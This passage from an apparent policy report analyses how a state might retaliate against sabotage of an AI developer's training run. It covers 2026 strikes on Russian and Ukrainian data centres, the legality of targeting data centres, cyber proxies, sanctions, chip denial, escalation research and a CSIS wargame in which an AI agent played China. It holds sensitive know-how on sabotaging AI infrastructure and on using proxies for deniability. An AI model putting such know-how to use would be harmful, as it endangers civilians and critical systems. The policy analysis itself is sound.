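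Russia continued its strikes. *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), by the Russian state agency Sputnik, counts six strikes on five data centres in October, based on Defence Ministry statements. In late November the ministry claimed to have hit the server rooms of MKM Telecom, according to the state broadcaster Vesti. It claimed another strike in Dnipro on 2 December, according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*, and one near Kyiv the next day, according to the military channel Zvezda.

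These claims are hard to check. The governor of the Dnipro region mentioned a fire in an office building in his morning report, but not a data centre, and the Russian site 7info notes that there is no independent confirmation that the building was the data centre.

Ukraine may have stopped striking Russian data centres, as press coverage up to early December appears to include no such strike after October. But the Ukrainian government doesn't seem to have announced a halt, and it may have preferred other targets once the refineries were available again.

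### How much damage the strikes did

The Russian sites hit in October held about 11% of the country's data centre capacity, and full repairs could take six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Russians had trouble paying in shops, ordering taxis and opening their stored photographs.

Yandex recovered most of its services much faster than it could repair its buildings. According to the newspaper Kommersant, it restored its key cloud services by 23 October and told customers that normal terms applied again from 19 November, six weeks after the first strike. Its engineers told Vedomosti that they set up a replacement zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months. The company permanently lost 2.84% of its cloud customers' data, but none from customers who had used its backup tools.

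The strikes may have done little damage to Yandex's AI work. Its three supercomputers, built with American chips that Russia can't easily replace, were in the data centres that Ukraine hit, so the Council on Foreign Relations expected a setback. But UA.News' *Rosja planuje umieścić centra danych pod ziemią z powodu ataków ukraińskich dronów* reports that, according to Yandex, all three survived intact and have been moved elsewhere. Yandex has investors to reassure, and outsiders can't easily check its claim. If it is true, Ukraine shut down two data centres and part of a third without destroying the machines that matter most for AI.

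An attacker would need many more drones for a frontier site. The three Yandex sites have a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, less than a sixth of what Amazon's Indiana site for Anthropic draws. A campus that large has many buildings, and a few drones would probably disable only some of them, as at Kaluga. They could do more harm by hitting the electrical equipment the buildings share.

Both countries are trying to protect their remaining digital infrastructure. Ukraine is moving its own underground, and in late October Russia's digital ministry advised companies to put their most important sites in bunkers or solid rock. Underground data centres cost 30 to 40% more, according to UA.News, and experts expect Russia to have five to ten of them by 2031, each with a capacity of 5 to 10 megawatts. At most, these would total 100 megawatts, less than the three Yandex sites had between them.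 A bunker can protect a copy of a model's weights, but is unlikely to support a frontier training run soon.

Other Russian companies are looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026). Ukraine would have to attack another country to hit those sites, which should give them some protection, but Iran's strikes on Amazon in the Gulf suggest that companies shouldn't rely on it.

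### Whether retaliation worked

If the strikes on Yandex were meant to stop Russia from attacking Ukraine's data centres, they had not worked by early December. Russia might have hit more of them without the strikes, but nobody can show this. The Russian lists for September and October can't be used to measure a decline because they come from different sources, which may have counted differently.

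Retaliation also had little chance of deterring Russia or Ukraine, which were already bombing each other's power stations, refineries and warehouses. A few data centres added little to what either side could expect to lose. Arvania and Belmark are at peace, and a single missile would change their relations completely. The same threat might frighten Belmark far more than it frightened Russia, although Belmark would be much less inclined to believe it.

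Attribution wasn't a problem in any of these cases. Everyone knew who was attacking Ukraine's data centres, and Zelenskyy publicly confirmed that Ukraine was responding. In the deterrence formula, d and a were both close to 1, which they wouldn't be for subtle corruption of a training run. Iran, Russia and Ukraine were also all fighting conventional wars, and none of them was responding to a cyberattack.

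The strikes are good evidence that data centres are easy to hit and that governments at war will hit them in reprisal. They provide very little evidence about whether a threat of missiles would deter covert sabotage in peacetime, because no government in 2026 had to decide whether to start a war over such sabotage. Belmark's main doubt was always whether Arvania would be willing to strike, and it can learn hardly anything about that from Ukraine.

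The strikes could still affect future conflicts by making attacks on data centres seem normal. A conservative estimate cited by CEOBS put the number of attacks at 27 by 17 October, and later attacks probably did less harm to the attacker's reputation than the first.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

If Arvania and Belmark did go to war, the law of armed conflict would limit what each could attack. The main rule is in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, usually called Additional Protocol I, which binds both Russia and Ukraine. Iran and the United States never ratified it, but most governments accept this rule as binding on everyone. It allows attacks only on military objectives. A building is a military objective if it meets two conditions:

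- By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Kubo Mačák, an expert in the law of armed conflict, applied this test to data centres in comments to Politico, which UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia* summarises. A data centre might qualify if it stores military intelligence or runs AI tools for the armed forces. It doesn't qualify merely because it hosts propaganda accounts or bot networks.

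Zelenskyy suggested that the Yandex strikes had reduced Russian bot activity, but independent researchers found no evidence that the strikes had directly disrupted Russian disinformation campaigns. Even if the strikes had done so, that alone would not have made the sites lawful targets.

On the usual reading, supporting the economy isn't enough either, because an effective contribution to "military action" means something closer to the fighting than paying taxes. The United States takes a broader view and includes objects that sustain a country's ability to wage war. On that view, a cloud company that keeps much of an enemy's economy running might conceivably qualify, and so might a leading AI company.

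Russia and Ukraine both claim their targets served the enemy's forces. UA.News reported that Ukraine's strikes were meant to disrupt military planning and communications. The Russian ministry said the site in Dnipro helped the Ukrainian army process intelligence and satellite images, which is close to Mačák's example. If these claims are true, the sites probably met the first condition. Neither government appears to have published evidence that would let outsiders judge the claims.

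Zelenskyy's talk of a mirror response doesn't help Ukraine's legal case. Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian buildings, so Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres can't justify attacks on civilian ones in Russia. But Ukraine could legally attack the Yandex sites if they were military objectives, even if its main motive was revenge. Whether they were depends on how each site was used and the advantage of destroying it.

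Joseph Jarnacki, a senior research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute in London, thinks strikes like these probably violate humanitarian law. He also considers them a dangerous precedent, because societies increasingly depend on digital services. In this account, Mačák set out the test but did not say whether the Yandex sites passed it. The two views are compatible, because it can be wrong to attack a site even if it serves an army.

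### Sites with both military and civilian users

Most big data centres have many customers, and an army may be one of them. The *Tallinn Manual* treats computer infrastructure with both military and civilian uses as a military objective. The military share doesn't have to be large, but the military use has to be at the site itself. Amazon sells cloud services to the American armed forces, but this doesn't make every Amazon building a target, so Iran would have needed reason to believe that the particular sites it struck were contributing to military action.

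The expected harm to civilians and their property must still not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must also do what it feasibly can to check the target and reduce the harm, for example by hitting only the building that the army uses. If the attacker isn't sure whether a normally civilian site has a military use, it must presume that the site doesn't.

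Lawyers disagree about how to count digital harm. Deaths, injuries and wrecked buildings clearly count, and so would the foreseeable deaths of patients whose hospital lost its records, but being unable to order a taxi probably doesn't. Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts thought that data is not an "object", so destroying it wouldn't in itself count as damage to civilian property. Mačák argued the opposite in a 2015 article. On the majority's view, the smashed servers would count, but the customer data that Yandex lost might not count in itself.

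Suppose Arvania and Belmark are at war, and Arvania wants to strike a Belmark data centre with three users. Belmark's army uses a tenth of the chips to analyse satellite images, a group of hospitals keeps its records there, and a developer is training a new model on the rest of the chips.

If the army would need weeks to find other chips, Belmark's commanders would have much less information in the meantime. That would give Arvania a definite military advantage, so the data centre would be a military objective. Arvania would still have to hit only the army's hall if it could, and call off the strike if it expected too many patients to die. If the army could switch to another site within the hour, destroying this one would achieve almost nothing, and the second condition, a definite military advantage, would probably not be met.

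Now suppose the army leaves and only the hospitals and the developer remain. The unfinished model contributes nothing to the fighting. The word "purpose" in the rule covers intended future use, so Arvania could argue that Belmark is building the model for its army. But nobody yet knows how well the model will work or when it will be ready, so any military advantage from attacking it is speculative, and the rule requires a definite one. If Belmark mainly wants the model for economic growth, Arvania's argument is weaker still.

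So Arvania would have the most trouble justifying an attack on the target it probably most wants to hit, the training run that could put Belmark ahead of Tarn. This is also a difficulty for mutual assured AI malfunction, whose threats include physical strikes on data centres.

Governments also have a duty to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible. Tarn could help by running the Arvanian army's work in a separate building, so that an enemy would have no lawful reason to bomb the building where Tarn trains its models. Tarn would lose some efficiency, because it could no longer use idle chips in one building for the other's work. The separation would protect the training run only from an enemy that cares about the law, and only until the army starts to depend on the models trained there.

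## Retaliating through proxies, sanctions and prosecutions

Arvania could also respond to the sabotage of Tarn without using its own hackers or missiles. It could pay a criminal gang to attack Belmark and deny any involvement. Or it could punish Belmark openly, with sanctions, criminal charges or a ban on buying its chips.

### Three ways to use a proxy

A proxy is a non-state group that acts for a state or with its support. Tim Maurer's book *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018), as summarised in *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations* (Weber, 2018), distinguishes three kinds of relationship. In delegation, the state gives tasks to a group it effectively controls, as the United States does with contractors such as Raytheon. In orchestration, it gives money and logistical help to a group that shares its aims, as Iran has done since 2012 with students who used to hack independently. In toleration,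 which Maurer calls "sanctioning" (unrelated to economic sanctions), the state ignores hackers it could stop, provided they attack targets abroad. Maurer considers this the usual pattern in the former Soviet Union.

Arvania would be delegating if it gave a contractor a list of Belmark's servers to disable. It would be orchestrating if it sent money to Belmark dissidents who already wanted to attack their government. It would be tolerating if its police ignored students who were attacking Belmark's government from a university in Arvania.

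A state's relationship with its hackers can change. According to Maurer, China tolerated its hackers in the 1990s, orchestrated them in the 2000s and has mostly delegated to them under Xi Jinping. Some groups work for several customers. Kovacs (2026), in *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Platform Used in Military and Critical Infrastructure Attacks*, describes QTFY, a group that sells hacking services to the Chinese government and others. Investigators who traced an attack to such a group would still have to find out which customer ordered it.

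*Projecting Power* (Mannan, 2020), a longer review of Maurer's book, lists several reasons why states use proxies. Some governments can't recruit enough skilled hackers. Others want to avoid casualties, or hope that hackers who work for the government won't attack it. Arvania already has capable hackers, so deniability would be its main reason to use proxies.

### Deniability weakens the message

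If a gang spoils one of Belmark's training runs and Belmark can't link the gang to Arvania, Belmark has no clear reason to retaliate against Arvania. But Belmark also doesn't know that Arvania has punished it, so it has no new reason to leave Tarn alone.

Suppose that if Arvania attacked openly, leaving Belmark certain who was responsible, it would gain 10 from better deterrence in future and lose 14 from Belmark's reply, a net loss of 4. If using a proxy halves Belmark's certainty and both effects shrink in proportion, Arvania gains 5 and loses 7, a net loss of 2. It would still be better off doing nothing, unless the damage to Belmark's project is valuable in itself.

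Using a proxy is worthwhile as a signal only if it reduces Belmark's retaliation by more than it reduces the deterrent effect. This could happen if Belmark's leaders were privately 80% sure that Arvania was responsible but had too little public evidence to justify retaliating. Arvania might then gain 8 and lose only 5.

The gap between private belief and public blame may be small. *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?* reports experiments in three surveys, which asked Americans about hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors, and finds that using proxies had a modest effect. The surveys measured public opinion, though, and officials with access to secret intelligence may judge differently.

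Michael Poznansky and Evan Perkoski argue in War on the Rocks that attackers are least likely to claim credit when they don't need the victim to do anything. That describes Belmark, which only wanted to delay Tarn's model. Arvania wants Belmark to change its behaviour, so Belmark must know who is responding. A proxy therefore suits the original sabotage better than it suits the retaliation.

Iran has partly got round this problem by using invented activist groups. The US Justice Department says in *Justice Department Disrupts Iranian Cyber Enabled Psychological Operations* that Iran's intelligence ministry runs one of them, Handala, which claimed the March 2026 attack on the medical company Stryker. On that account, Handala is a front for the state rather than an independent proxy. A front can announce that an attack is retaliation without the government having to claim it. Handala said it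 was responding to "ongoing cyber assaults" on Iran's allies, as well as to the school bombing. In July, the Iranian state television channel Press TV relayed another of Handala's threats and called the group "heroic" in *Handala warns of expanded cyber campaign against US critical infrastructure* (2026).

American officials clearly received the message. But eight days after the Stryker attack, the Justice Department publicly named the ministry behind Handala, which left Iran little deniability. Handala had also cited more than one grievance, which made it harder to tell what the United States would have to stop doing to avoid another attack.

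### Proxies with their own plans

A proxy may also do something its sponsor never wanted. In August 2026 the US Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* described a group of hackers that frequently worked for the same Iranian ministry. From late 2023, three of the group's members stole data from American companies, including banks and energy and IT firms, and in the summer of 2024 they broke into federal, state and local government offices.

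The Treasury says some members put their own profits ahead of operations for the ministry. In the spring of 2025, two of them broke into an Iranian telecommunications company and stole its data. Another had earlier taken control of a wallet holding more than $30,000 in Bitcoin. Four of the hackers were among 17 people charged that month. Prosecutors linked the 17 to the Mabna Institute, an Iranian company that allegedly hacked for the Revolutionary Guards, other government bodies and universities (Vicens, 2026, *DOJ unseals new charges against 17 hackers in Iran-backed campaign*). These accusations come from a government that was imposing sanctions, and they concern theft rather than sabotage, though people who hack for money have an obvious reason to take other work.

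*Can States Calculate the Risks of Using Cyber Proxies?* (2016) warns that a proxy may turn the tools it has received against the state that supplied them, or pursue wider aims and accidentally escalate a crisis. When the target is an AI project, the proxy may also help another of the sponsor's rivals. If Arvania hires a gang to corrupt Belmark's model weights, the gang could copy them first and sell them to Dorland.

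Sponsors try to prevent this by screening proxies, supervising them and hiring competing groups. But supervision leaves evidence. Mannan describes Chosun Expo, a North Korean front company that also did ordinary programming for paying clients. A manager oversaw the staff, and a separate political attaché monitored them. American prosecutors described these arrangements in a 2018 complaint against one employee, Park Jin Hyok. If Arvania wanted a proxy it could control, it would risk similar exposure. Maurer thinks control is still in a state's interest, because it helps the state manage escalation and stop its tools from spreading.

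### Punishing Belmark openly

Sanctions can freeze a person's or organisation's assets and stop others from doing business with them. An indictment formally accuses named people of a crime, and an expulsion sends diplomats home. Everyone can see who imposed these penalties, and a government can announce what would make it lift them. They carry much less risk of war than a missile strike, so Belmark is more likely to believe that Arvania would use them.

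Charges against state hackers rarely lead to a trial, because their own government won't hand them over. The charges still make foreign travel risky for the accused and let prosecutors publish detailed evidence, which can increase the damage to the attacker's reputation (N in the formula). But a charge against a junior officer may hardly trouble the minister who approved the operation.

Three well-known attacks show what has happened after such penalties.

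| Attack | State blamed | Time until a victim's government or ally formally blamed it | Main penalties | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, November 2014 | North Korea | 25 days | US sanctions in January 2015; charges in 2018 | Bank thefts and the WannaCry attack |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russia | Days for Ukraine; nearly eight months for the US and UK | US sanctions in March 2018; EU sanctions and US charges in 2020 | More attacks by the same military unit |
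| Albanian government, July 2022 | Iran | 54 days | Albania cut diplomatic relations; US sanctions two days later | Another attack within days, and more in later years |

Sony is the closest precedent for Tarn because it was a private company whose government responded on its behalf. Hackers wiped its computers, leaked emails and unreleased films, and later demanded that it withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. President Obama promised a proportional response. North Korea then lost its internet connection for several hours, but the United States didn't publicly say whether it was responsible, so the outage did little to warn anyone else.

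The sanctions of January 2015 covered three organisations and ten people. In 2016 alleged North Korean hackers tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and took $81 million, according to Mannan. In 2017 the WannaCry program, which the United States also blamed on North Korea, locked computers around the world. The charges over Sony came almost four years after the attack.

NotPetya looked like criminal ransomware, but its victims had no reliable way to recover their files. Ukraine's security service accused Russia within days. The United States and Britain did not do so until February 2018, when the White House promised "international consequences". The American sanctions that followed were also for Russian interference in the 2016 election, so Russia couldn't tell how much of the punishment was for NotPetya. One of the main targets, Russia's military intelligence agency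 (the GRU), was already under American sanctions.

American prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya, the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics and attacks on Ukraine's power grid. In 2022 their unit tried to cause another blackout in Ukraine. It doesn't appear to have released another worm as destructive as NotPetya in those years. The penalties may have contributed to this, but NotPetya also hit companies in Russia, which gave the unit a good reason not to repeat it.

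Albania imposed the most severe diplomatic penalty when it broke off relations with Iran over a cyberattack. It gave the Iranian embassy's staff 24 hours to leave, which its prime minister called "fully proportionate", according to The Record's *US sanctions Iran intelligence agency over Albania cyberattack* (2022). CyberScoop (2022) called the break in relations unprecedented. Researchers found that several groups had carried out different parts of the attack, but Albania still blamed Iran.

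The United States then sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry and its minister. The ministry was already under American sanctions for supporting terrorism and abusing human rights, according to USIP's *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Intelligence Ministry* (2022), so the new ones probably added little. The next day, Albania accused Iran of another cyberattack, according to JNS's *US puts Tehran's intelligence under sanctions for malign cyber activities*. Albania had already cut diplomatic relations with Iran, so it could not retaliate that way again.

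The ministry's fronts continued their leaks and destructive attacks from 2022 to 2025, according to Recorded Future (2026), a security company. In March 2026 the United States seized the web domain that one front had used to claim responsibility for the Albanian attack, and two domains used by Handala. Handala's website was working again the next day, according to Reuters' *Iran-linked hackers restore website after US seizes domains* (2026).

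None of the three states visibly stopped attacking, though they might have attacked more without the penalties. Individuals can be hard to deter as well. The United States sanctioned the Iranian hacker Behzad Mesri in 2018 over the attempted extortion of an American media company, and again in 2019. According to the Treasury, by the summer of 2023 he was co-leading the group that later robbed the Iranian telecommunications company.

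Maurer expects large penalties to make states control their proxies more tightly, but small penalties may only make hackers better at hiding. If so, weak sanctions could make the next attack harder to attribute.

The best counterexample is China's 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets. Weber credits the American indictment of five Chinese officers with reducing Chinese espionage, but the later threat of sanctions may also have helped. China had far more trade to lose than North Korea or Iran. Weber also says that Iran turned towards espionage after the 2015 nuclear deal, which relaxed sanctions on it. A state may have more reason for restraint if it expects to gain something it could later lose.

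### Withholding chips and cloud services

Arvania could respond in a way specific to AI by ending sales of advanced chips to Belmark or cutting off Belmark's developers from cloud services. Either measure would make it harder for Belmark to compete in AI, and Arvania could promise to restore access once Belmark had compensated Tarn.

An export ban on chips works more slowly than a cloud cutoff, because the chips Belmark already owns keep working. The ban does little to a current training run and mainly takes effect when Belmark needs to expand or replace its chips. A cloud provider can close an account within minutes. Even government customers can lose services: in September 2025 Microsoft disabled some for a unit of Israel's defence ministry over reports of mass surveillance. But Belmark's developers could move to a provider in another country, and other foreign customers might start to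 doubt that Arvania's companies are reliable.

Threatening to cut off Belmark's access to Arvania's chips and cloud services works only if Belmark still has that access. Suppose the access is worth 50 to Belmark. At the original 21% chance of punishment, the threat creates an expected loss of 10.5, just enough to deter an attack worth 10. If existing controls already deny Belmark four-fifths of that access, Arvania can threaten only the remaining 10, and the expected loss falls to 2.1, too little to deter the attack.

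This is a serious weakness against China. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has revised the limits several times. These controls leave the United States with less it can threaten to withhold, however much they slow Chinese AI. Arvania could sell Belmark more chips to have something to withhold, but the chips would help Belmark catch up with Tarn. However, if Belmark were catching up, it might fear Tarn's model less and so have less reason to sabotage it.

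Smuggling also weakens export controls. The Treasury describes a network of more than 20 companies and people that helped Iranian military institutions obtain sensitive equipment through front companies. One Hong Kong company acted as an intermediary for laser equipment meant for a university under American, European and UN sanctions. Belmark could probably get some chips the same way, but smuggling tens of thousands for a frontier data centre would be much harder to hide.

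Denying chips to Dorland, which has no serious AI project, would hardly hurt it at all.

### Choosing a response for Tarn

The table compares the main options. The entries are rough judgements, and they assume that Belmark is the target.

| | Cyber operation | Physical strike | Proxy attack | Economic or legal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to carry out, after months or years of preparation | Hours or days, if the site is within range | Weeks or months, unless the proxy already has access | Days for expulsions and some sanctions; often years for charges |
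| Visibility | Belmark may think it is a fault | Obvious to everyone | Damage may be visible, but the sponsor is hidden | Public |
| Control | Good only with detailed knowledge of the target | Arvania chooses the building, but people nearby may die | Poor | Good at first, but trade losses can spread |
| Reversibility | Good for a short outage, poor for corrupted data | None | Depends on what the proxy does | Good for sanctions and cloud access |
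| Legal threshold | Usually a breach by Belmark that justifies a countermeasure | An armed attack | The same as for Arvania's own attack, if Arvania gives the orders | None for retorsion; evidence against named people for charges |
| Clarity of message | Low, unless Arvania explains it | High, but Belmark may see it as the start of a war | Low | High, if Arvania names the offence and the conditions for relief |

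Suppose first that Arvania has intercepted Belmark officials discussing the tampering, and is 97% sure that Belmark did it. Arvania could publish part of the evidence, expel some diplomats and suspend Belmark's access to Arvanian cloud services until Belmark compensated Tarn. It could also charge the operatives if investigators identified them. If the operatives were still inside Tarn's systems, Arvania might also disable the operatives' servers. It has no reason to conceal its retaliation by using a proxy, and a missile strike would be unlawful and reckless.

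Sanctions can deter more than their mild reputation suggests, because Belmark may readily believe that Arvania would impose them. Suppose Belmark thinks there is a 90% chance that it would. With the original estimates for recognition and attribution, the chance of punishment is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 38%. To deter an attack worth 10, the harm to Belmark from sanctions then has to be only about 27, compared with 122 for the cyber operation and 265 for the missile. If Belmark also fears Tarn's model and has a motive of 20, the harm has to be about 53. Sanctions that severe would hurt Arvania's own companies too, so Belmark might doubt that Arvania would impose them.

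Now suppose Dorland may have faked the evidence, and Arvania is only 73% sure that Belmark did it. That is below the 80% it needed for its original retaliation, but a milder response has a lower threshold. If suspending a voluntary research exchange is worth 3 when Belmark is guilty and −5 when it is innocent, Arvania needs to be only 62.5% sure. The suspension is therefore worthwhile at 73%, and Arvania can end it if the evidence changes.

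Arvania could also ask Belmark in private for an explanation, and offer a reward for information. The United States offers up to $10 million for information on people who attack its critical infrastructure for a foreign government. Arvania should wait to bring charges until it has evidence against particular people.

If Arvania were 73% certain that Belmark was responsible, there would be a 27% chance that the gang was attacking a country that had done nothing to Tarn. A proxy could look especially tempting when the evidence is weak, because Arvania wouldn't have to justify its accusation to anyone. But if Belmark were innocent and traced the gang to Arvania, it would have a grievance and better evidence than Arvania had.

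## Whether retaliation escalates

Suppose Arvania is confident that Belmark was responsible, and disables the servers that Belmark's operatives used. Belmark might only complain, or it might wipe Tarn's computers, in which case Arvania would have to decide whether to retaliate again.

The risk of escalation affects deterrence in two opposite ways. If cyber exchanges rarely escalate, Arvania can retaliate without much fear, so Belmark should raise its estimate of r, the chance that Arvania retaliates. But C, the harm Belmark expects from retaliation, falls, because part of that harm would come from escalation.

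### Intensity, spread and intention

A conflict can escalate by becoming more intense or by spreading to new targets. It becomes more intense if Belmark answers a ten-week delay to its training with a forty-week delay to Tarn's, or answers a cyber operation with missiles. It spreads if Belmark attacks Arvania's banks instead of Tarn, or if two countries already at war add data centres to their targets, as Russia and Ukraine did in autumn 2026.

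Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, say that escalation happens when one side crosses a threshold that at least one side considers critical. The two governments needn't agree on where the threshold is. For example, Arvania may think that cutting the power to a data centre is a mild reply because nobody gets hurt, while Belmark regards any attack on its power supply as an act of war.

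Lawfare's *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence* describes deliberate escalation as a government trying to show resolve and "win" by increasing effort or violence. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, compared it to climbing a ladder. Escalation is inadvertent when a government crosses its rival's threshold without meaning to, for example because the rival misunderstands a limited operation.

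Threats can discourage deliberate escalation, but they may make inadvertent escalation worse. If Belmark has already mistaken a limited operation for the start of a war, a threat from Arvania will seem to confirm that war has begun.

### Why most cyber exchanges have stayed small

Borghard and Lonergan think cyber operations are poor tools for escalating. If Belmark's leaders want to hit back much harder than Arvania did, their hackers may not have access to anything important that week, for the same reasons that Arvania needed months to prepare. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that American cyber capabilities rarely last six months.

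Even a successful attack may do less harm than Belmark's leaders want. Borghard and Lonergan draw a comparison with Hurricane Sandy, which left more than 8.5 million people in the United States without power in 2012, some for weeks. The outages killed about 50 people. A cyberattack with the same effects would be extraordinary, yet even a limited military operation could kill far more people.

Belmark would also use up its access and lose any intelligence that the access provided. Leaders are unlikely to order a missile strike over a cyberattack that killed nobody. Each exchange takes time, because both sides have to find new ways into each other's networks, and this delay gives them a chance to calm down and negotiate through diplomats.

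The record fits this argument. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness compiled data on cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and the responses to them. According to Borghard and Lonergan, the three found that rivals tended to respond only to minor incidents. Most responses that escalated were still mild, and usually within one step of the original incident's severity. In a 2019 Cato Institute paper, Valeriano and Jensen wrote that cyber operations had not been escalatory so far, but warned that a more aggressive American policy could change this.

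These data are a limited guide to the future because they include only incidents that somebody made public, and because governments choose which attacks to carry out. If governments avoid the attacks most likely to start a war, the data will show little escalation even if those attacks would have caused it.

Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov's *Invisible Digital Front* (2019) compares the timing of cyberattacks and physical fighting in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016, and includes a similar analysis for Syria. The cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting, and hackers on both sides had trouble even responding to events on the battlefield. This is good evidence that hacking didn't make those wars more violent. Because both wars were already under way, the study can't show whether hacking could start a war between countries at peace, which is Arvania's worry.

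### What the public would support

Survey experiments can separate the means of an attack from the damage it does, which is almost impossible with real cases. Kreps and Schneider (2019) recruited Americans through an online labour market and had each read about an attack on critical American infrastructure. The attack was a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear attack, and the severity of the damage also varied. Schneider (2018) had outlined a design with nine such scenarios, all involving a power plant.

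People were less willing to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects, according to a summary in *Responding to Uncertainty*. This suggests that the distinction between cyber and physical attacks acts as a firebreak, helping to stop conflicts from escalating. If so, Arvania's public might tolerate a restrained response if Belmark disabled a data centre through the network, but not if Belmark bombed it.

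Other surveys also found restraint. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports an experiment with 800 people. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and only 18% wanted an offensive cyber operation.

Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found that American casualties from a cyberattack greatly increased public support for retaliatory airstrikes. Leal and Musgrave, whose research is described in The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), found that support for harsher retaliation rose gradually with the perceived severity of the attack, with no sharp line between milder and severe attacks. People generally preferred to retaliate by cyber means.

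Public opinion can make leaders more or less willing to retaliate, but it doesn't decide what they do. Many survey respondents would also find a sabotaged training run harder to understand than an attack on a power plant, because the damage is harder to picture.

### Why past restraint may not last

Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham argue in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) that a state may mistake spying for preparation for an attack. In peacetime, a state that found intruders in its networks could watch them for a month to learn what they wanted, but during a military crisis with a rival, it might assume they were preparing an attack and strike first.

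Buchanan and Cunningham studied a possible crisis between the United States and China because they thought any special danger from cyber operations would most likely appear there. Most of the small exchanges in the incident data happened outside such a crisis, so they don't contradict this concern.

James Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* is mainly about nuclear weapons. An intruder may want only to spy on a rival's military communications, but if the same network carries nuclear orders, the rival may think somebody is trying to disable its deterrent. Malicious software can also spread from a non-nuclear system to a nuclear one, even if its makers did not intend it to. The more equipment civilian, military and nuclear users share, the harder it is to attack one of them without alarming the others.

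Jason Healey, the former White House official, and the political scientist Robert Jervis offer a way to reconcile the two views in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020). They think that in relatively peaceful times, cyber operations relieve pressure by giving leaders a way to respond without killing anyone. In an acute crisis, however, the same capabilities can make war more likely.

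There is hardly any evidence from acute crises. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* cautions that nobody has seen how cyber operations would affect such a crisis between nuclear-armed equals. Most of the evidence against escalation comes from calmer periods, when Healey and Jervis would expect restraint anyway.

### What players do in wargames

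Wargames partly substitute for the missing cases. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a game that 580 people played in 115 teams, at places including military colleges and universities. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute over territory with an equally strong neighbour. In one scenario, the neighbour had taken over the disputed region. In a more intense one, it had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons.

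Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. The first group had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for a while. The second learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. The third was in both positions, and the fourth was in neither.

| The team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert in the milder scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the more intense scenario |
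|---|---|---|
| Had the cyber weapon and was not vulnerable | 41% | 21% |
| Had the cyber weapon and was vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| Was vulnerable and had no cyber weapon | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Teams whose nuclear weapons were vulnerable, and who had no cyber weapon of their own, never used their nuclear weapons first. Many of their members said the vulnerability made them more cautious. Many researchers had expected fear to be the main danger, because a state that might lose its nuclear weapons has a reason to use them first.

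Confidence seems to have been more dangerous. Among teams that had the weapon in the more intense scenario, 82% of those that were not vulnerable used it, as did 92% of those that were. Some combined it with air or naval attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces. Just over 30% of the teams without the weapon wrote one into their plans, though nothing in their briefing suggested they had it.

Only about ten teams used nuclear weapons, so the exact percentages aren't reliable. The teams also planned without an opponent who could respond, so the game can show who chose to escalate but not how a spiral would develop. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon much more effective than a real one would probably be.

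Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2022), in *A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang*, also drew on a two-year series of crisis games with more than 500 players. They found that cyber operations had little influence on the overall level of violence. Players mainly used them to support diplomacy before a war and the armed forces during it. The two findings are consistent if ordinary hacking does little to escalate a crisis, but a state is tempted to take other risks when it has a weapon that seems decisive. Arvania might take such risks if it thought it could shut down all of Belmark's AI at will.

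Two crisis exercises described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* had more reassuring results. They were held in 2023 with 29 players, all with at least ten years of experience in national security. Some players knew how far a nuclear-armed rival had adopted AI, and others didn't. Knowing this made no statistically significant difference to their choices in the opening round, when more than 60% of each group combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. With only 29 players, the exercises could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also concerned AI as an aid to military decisions, and the rival wasn't about to gain a lasting lead.

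### The Red Kraken exercise

On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran an exercise in which members of Congress played the United States and an AI agent played China. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the developers had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations. In the scenario, set in summer 2027, China quarantined Taiwan and attacked transport networks to slow the movement of American forces.

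Each side spread a limited number of tokens over ten possible targets, and won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. The agent first disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days. It then also targeted the software and IT services that connect shipping companies with their customers. When the American players left AI cargo-planning systems undefended, the agent attacked the data those systems relied on.

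Like the tampering at Tarn, the last move left the equipment working and corrupted the information people used to make decisions. It suggests that such sabotage would suit an attacker who only needs to gain a few days.

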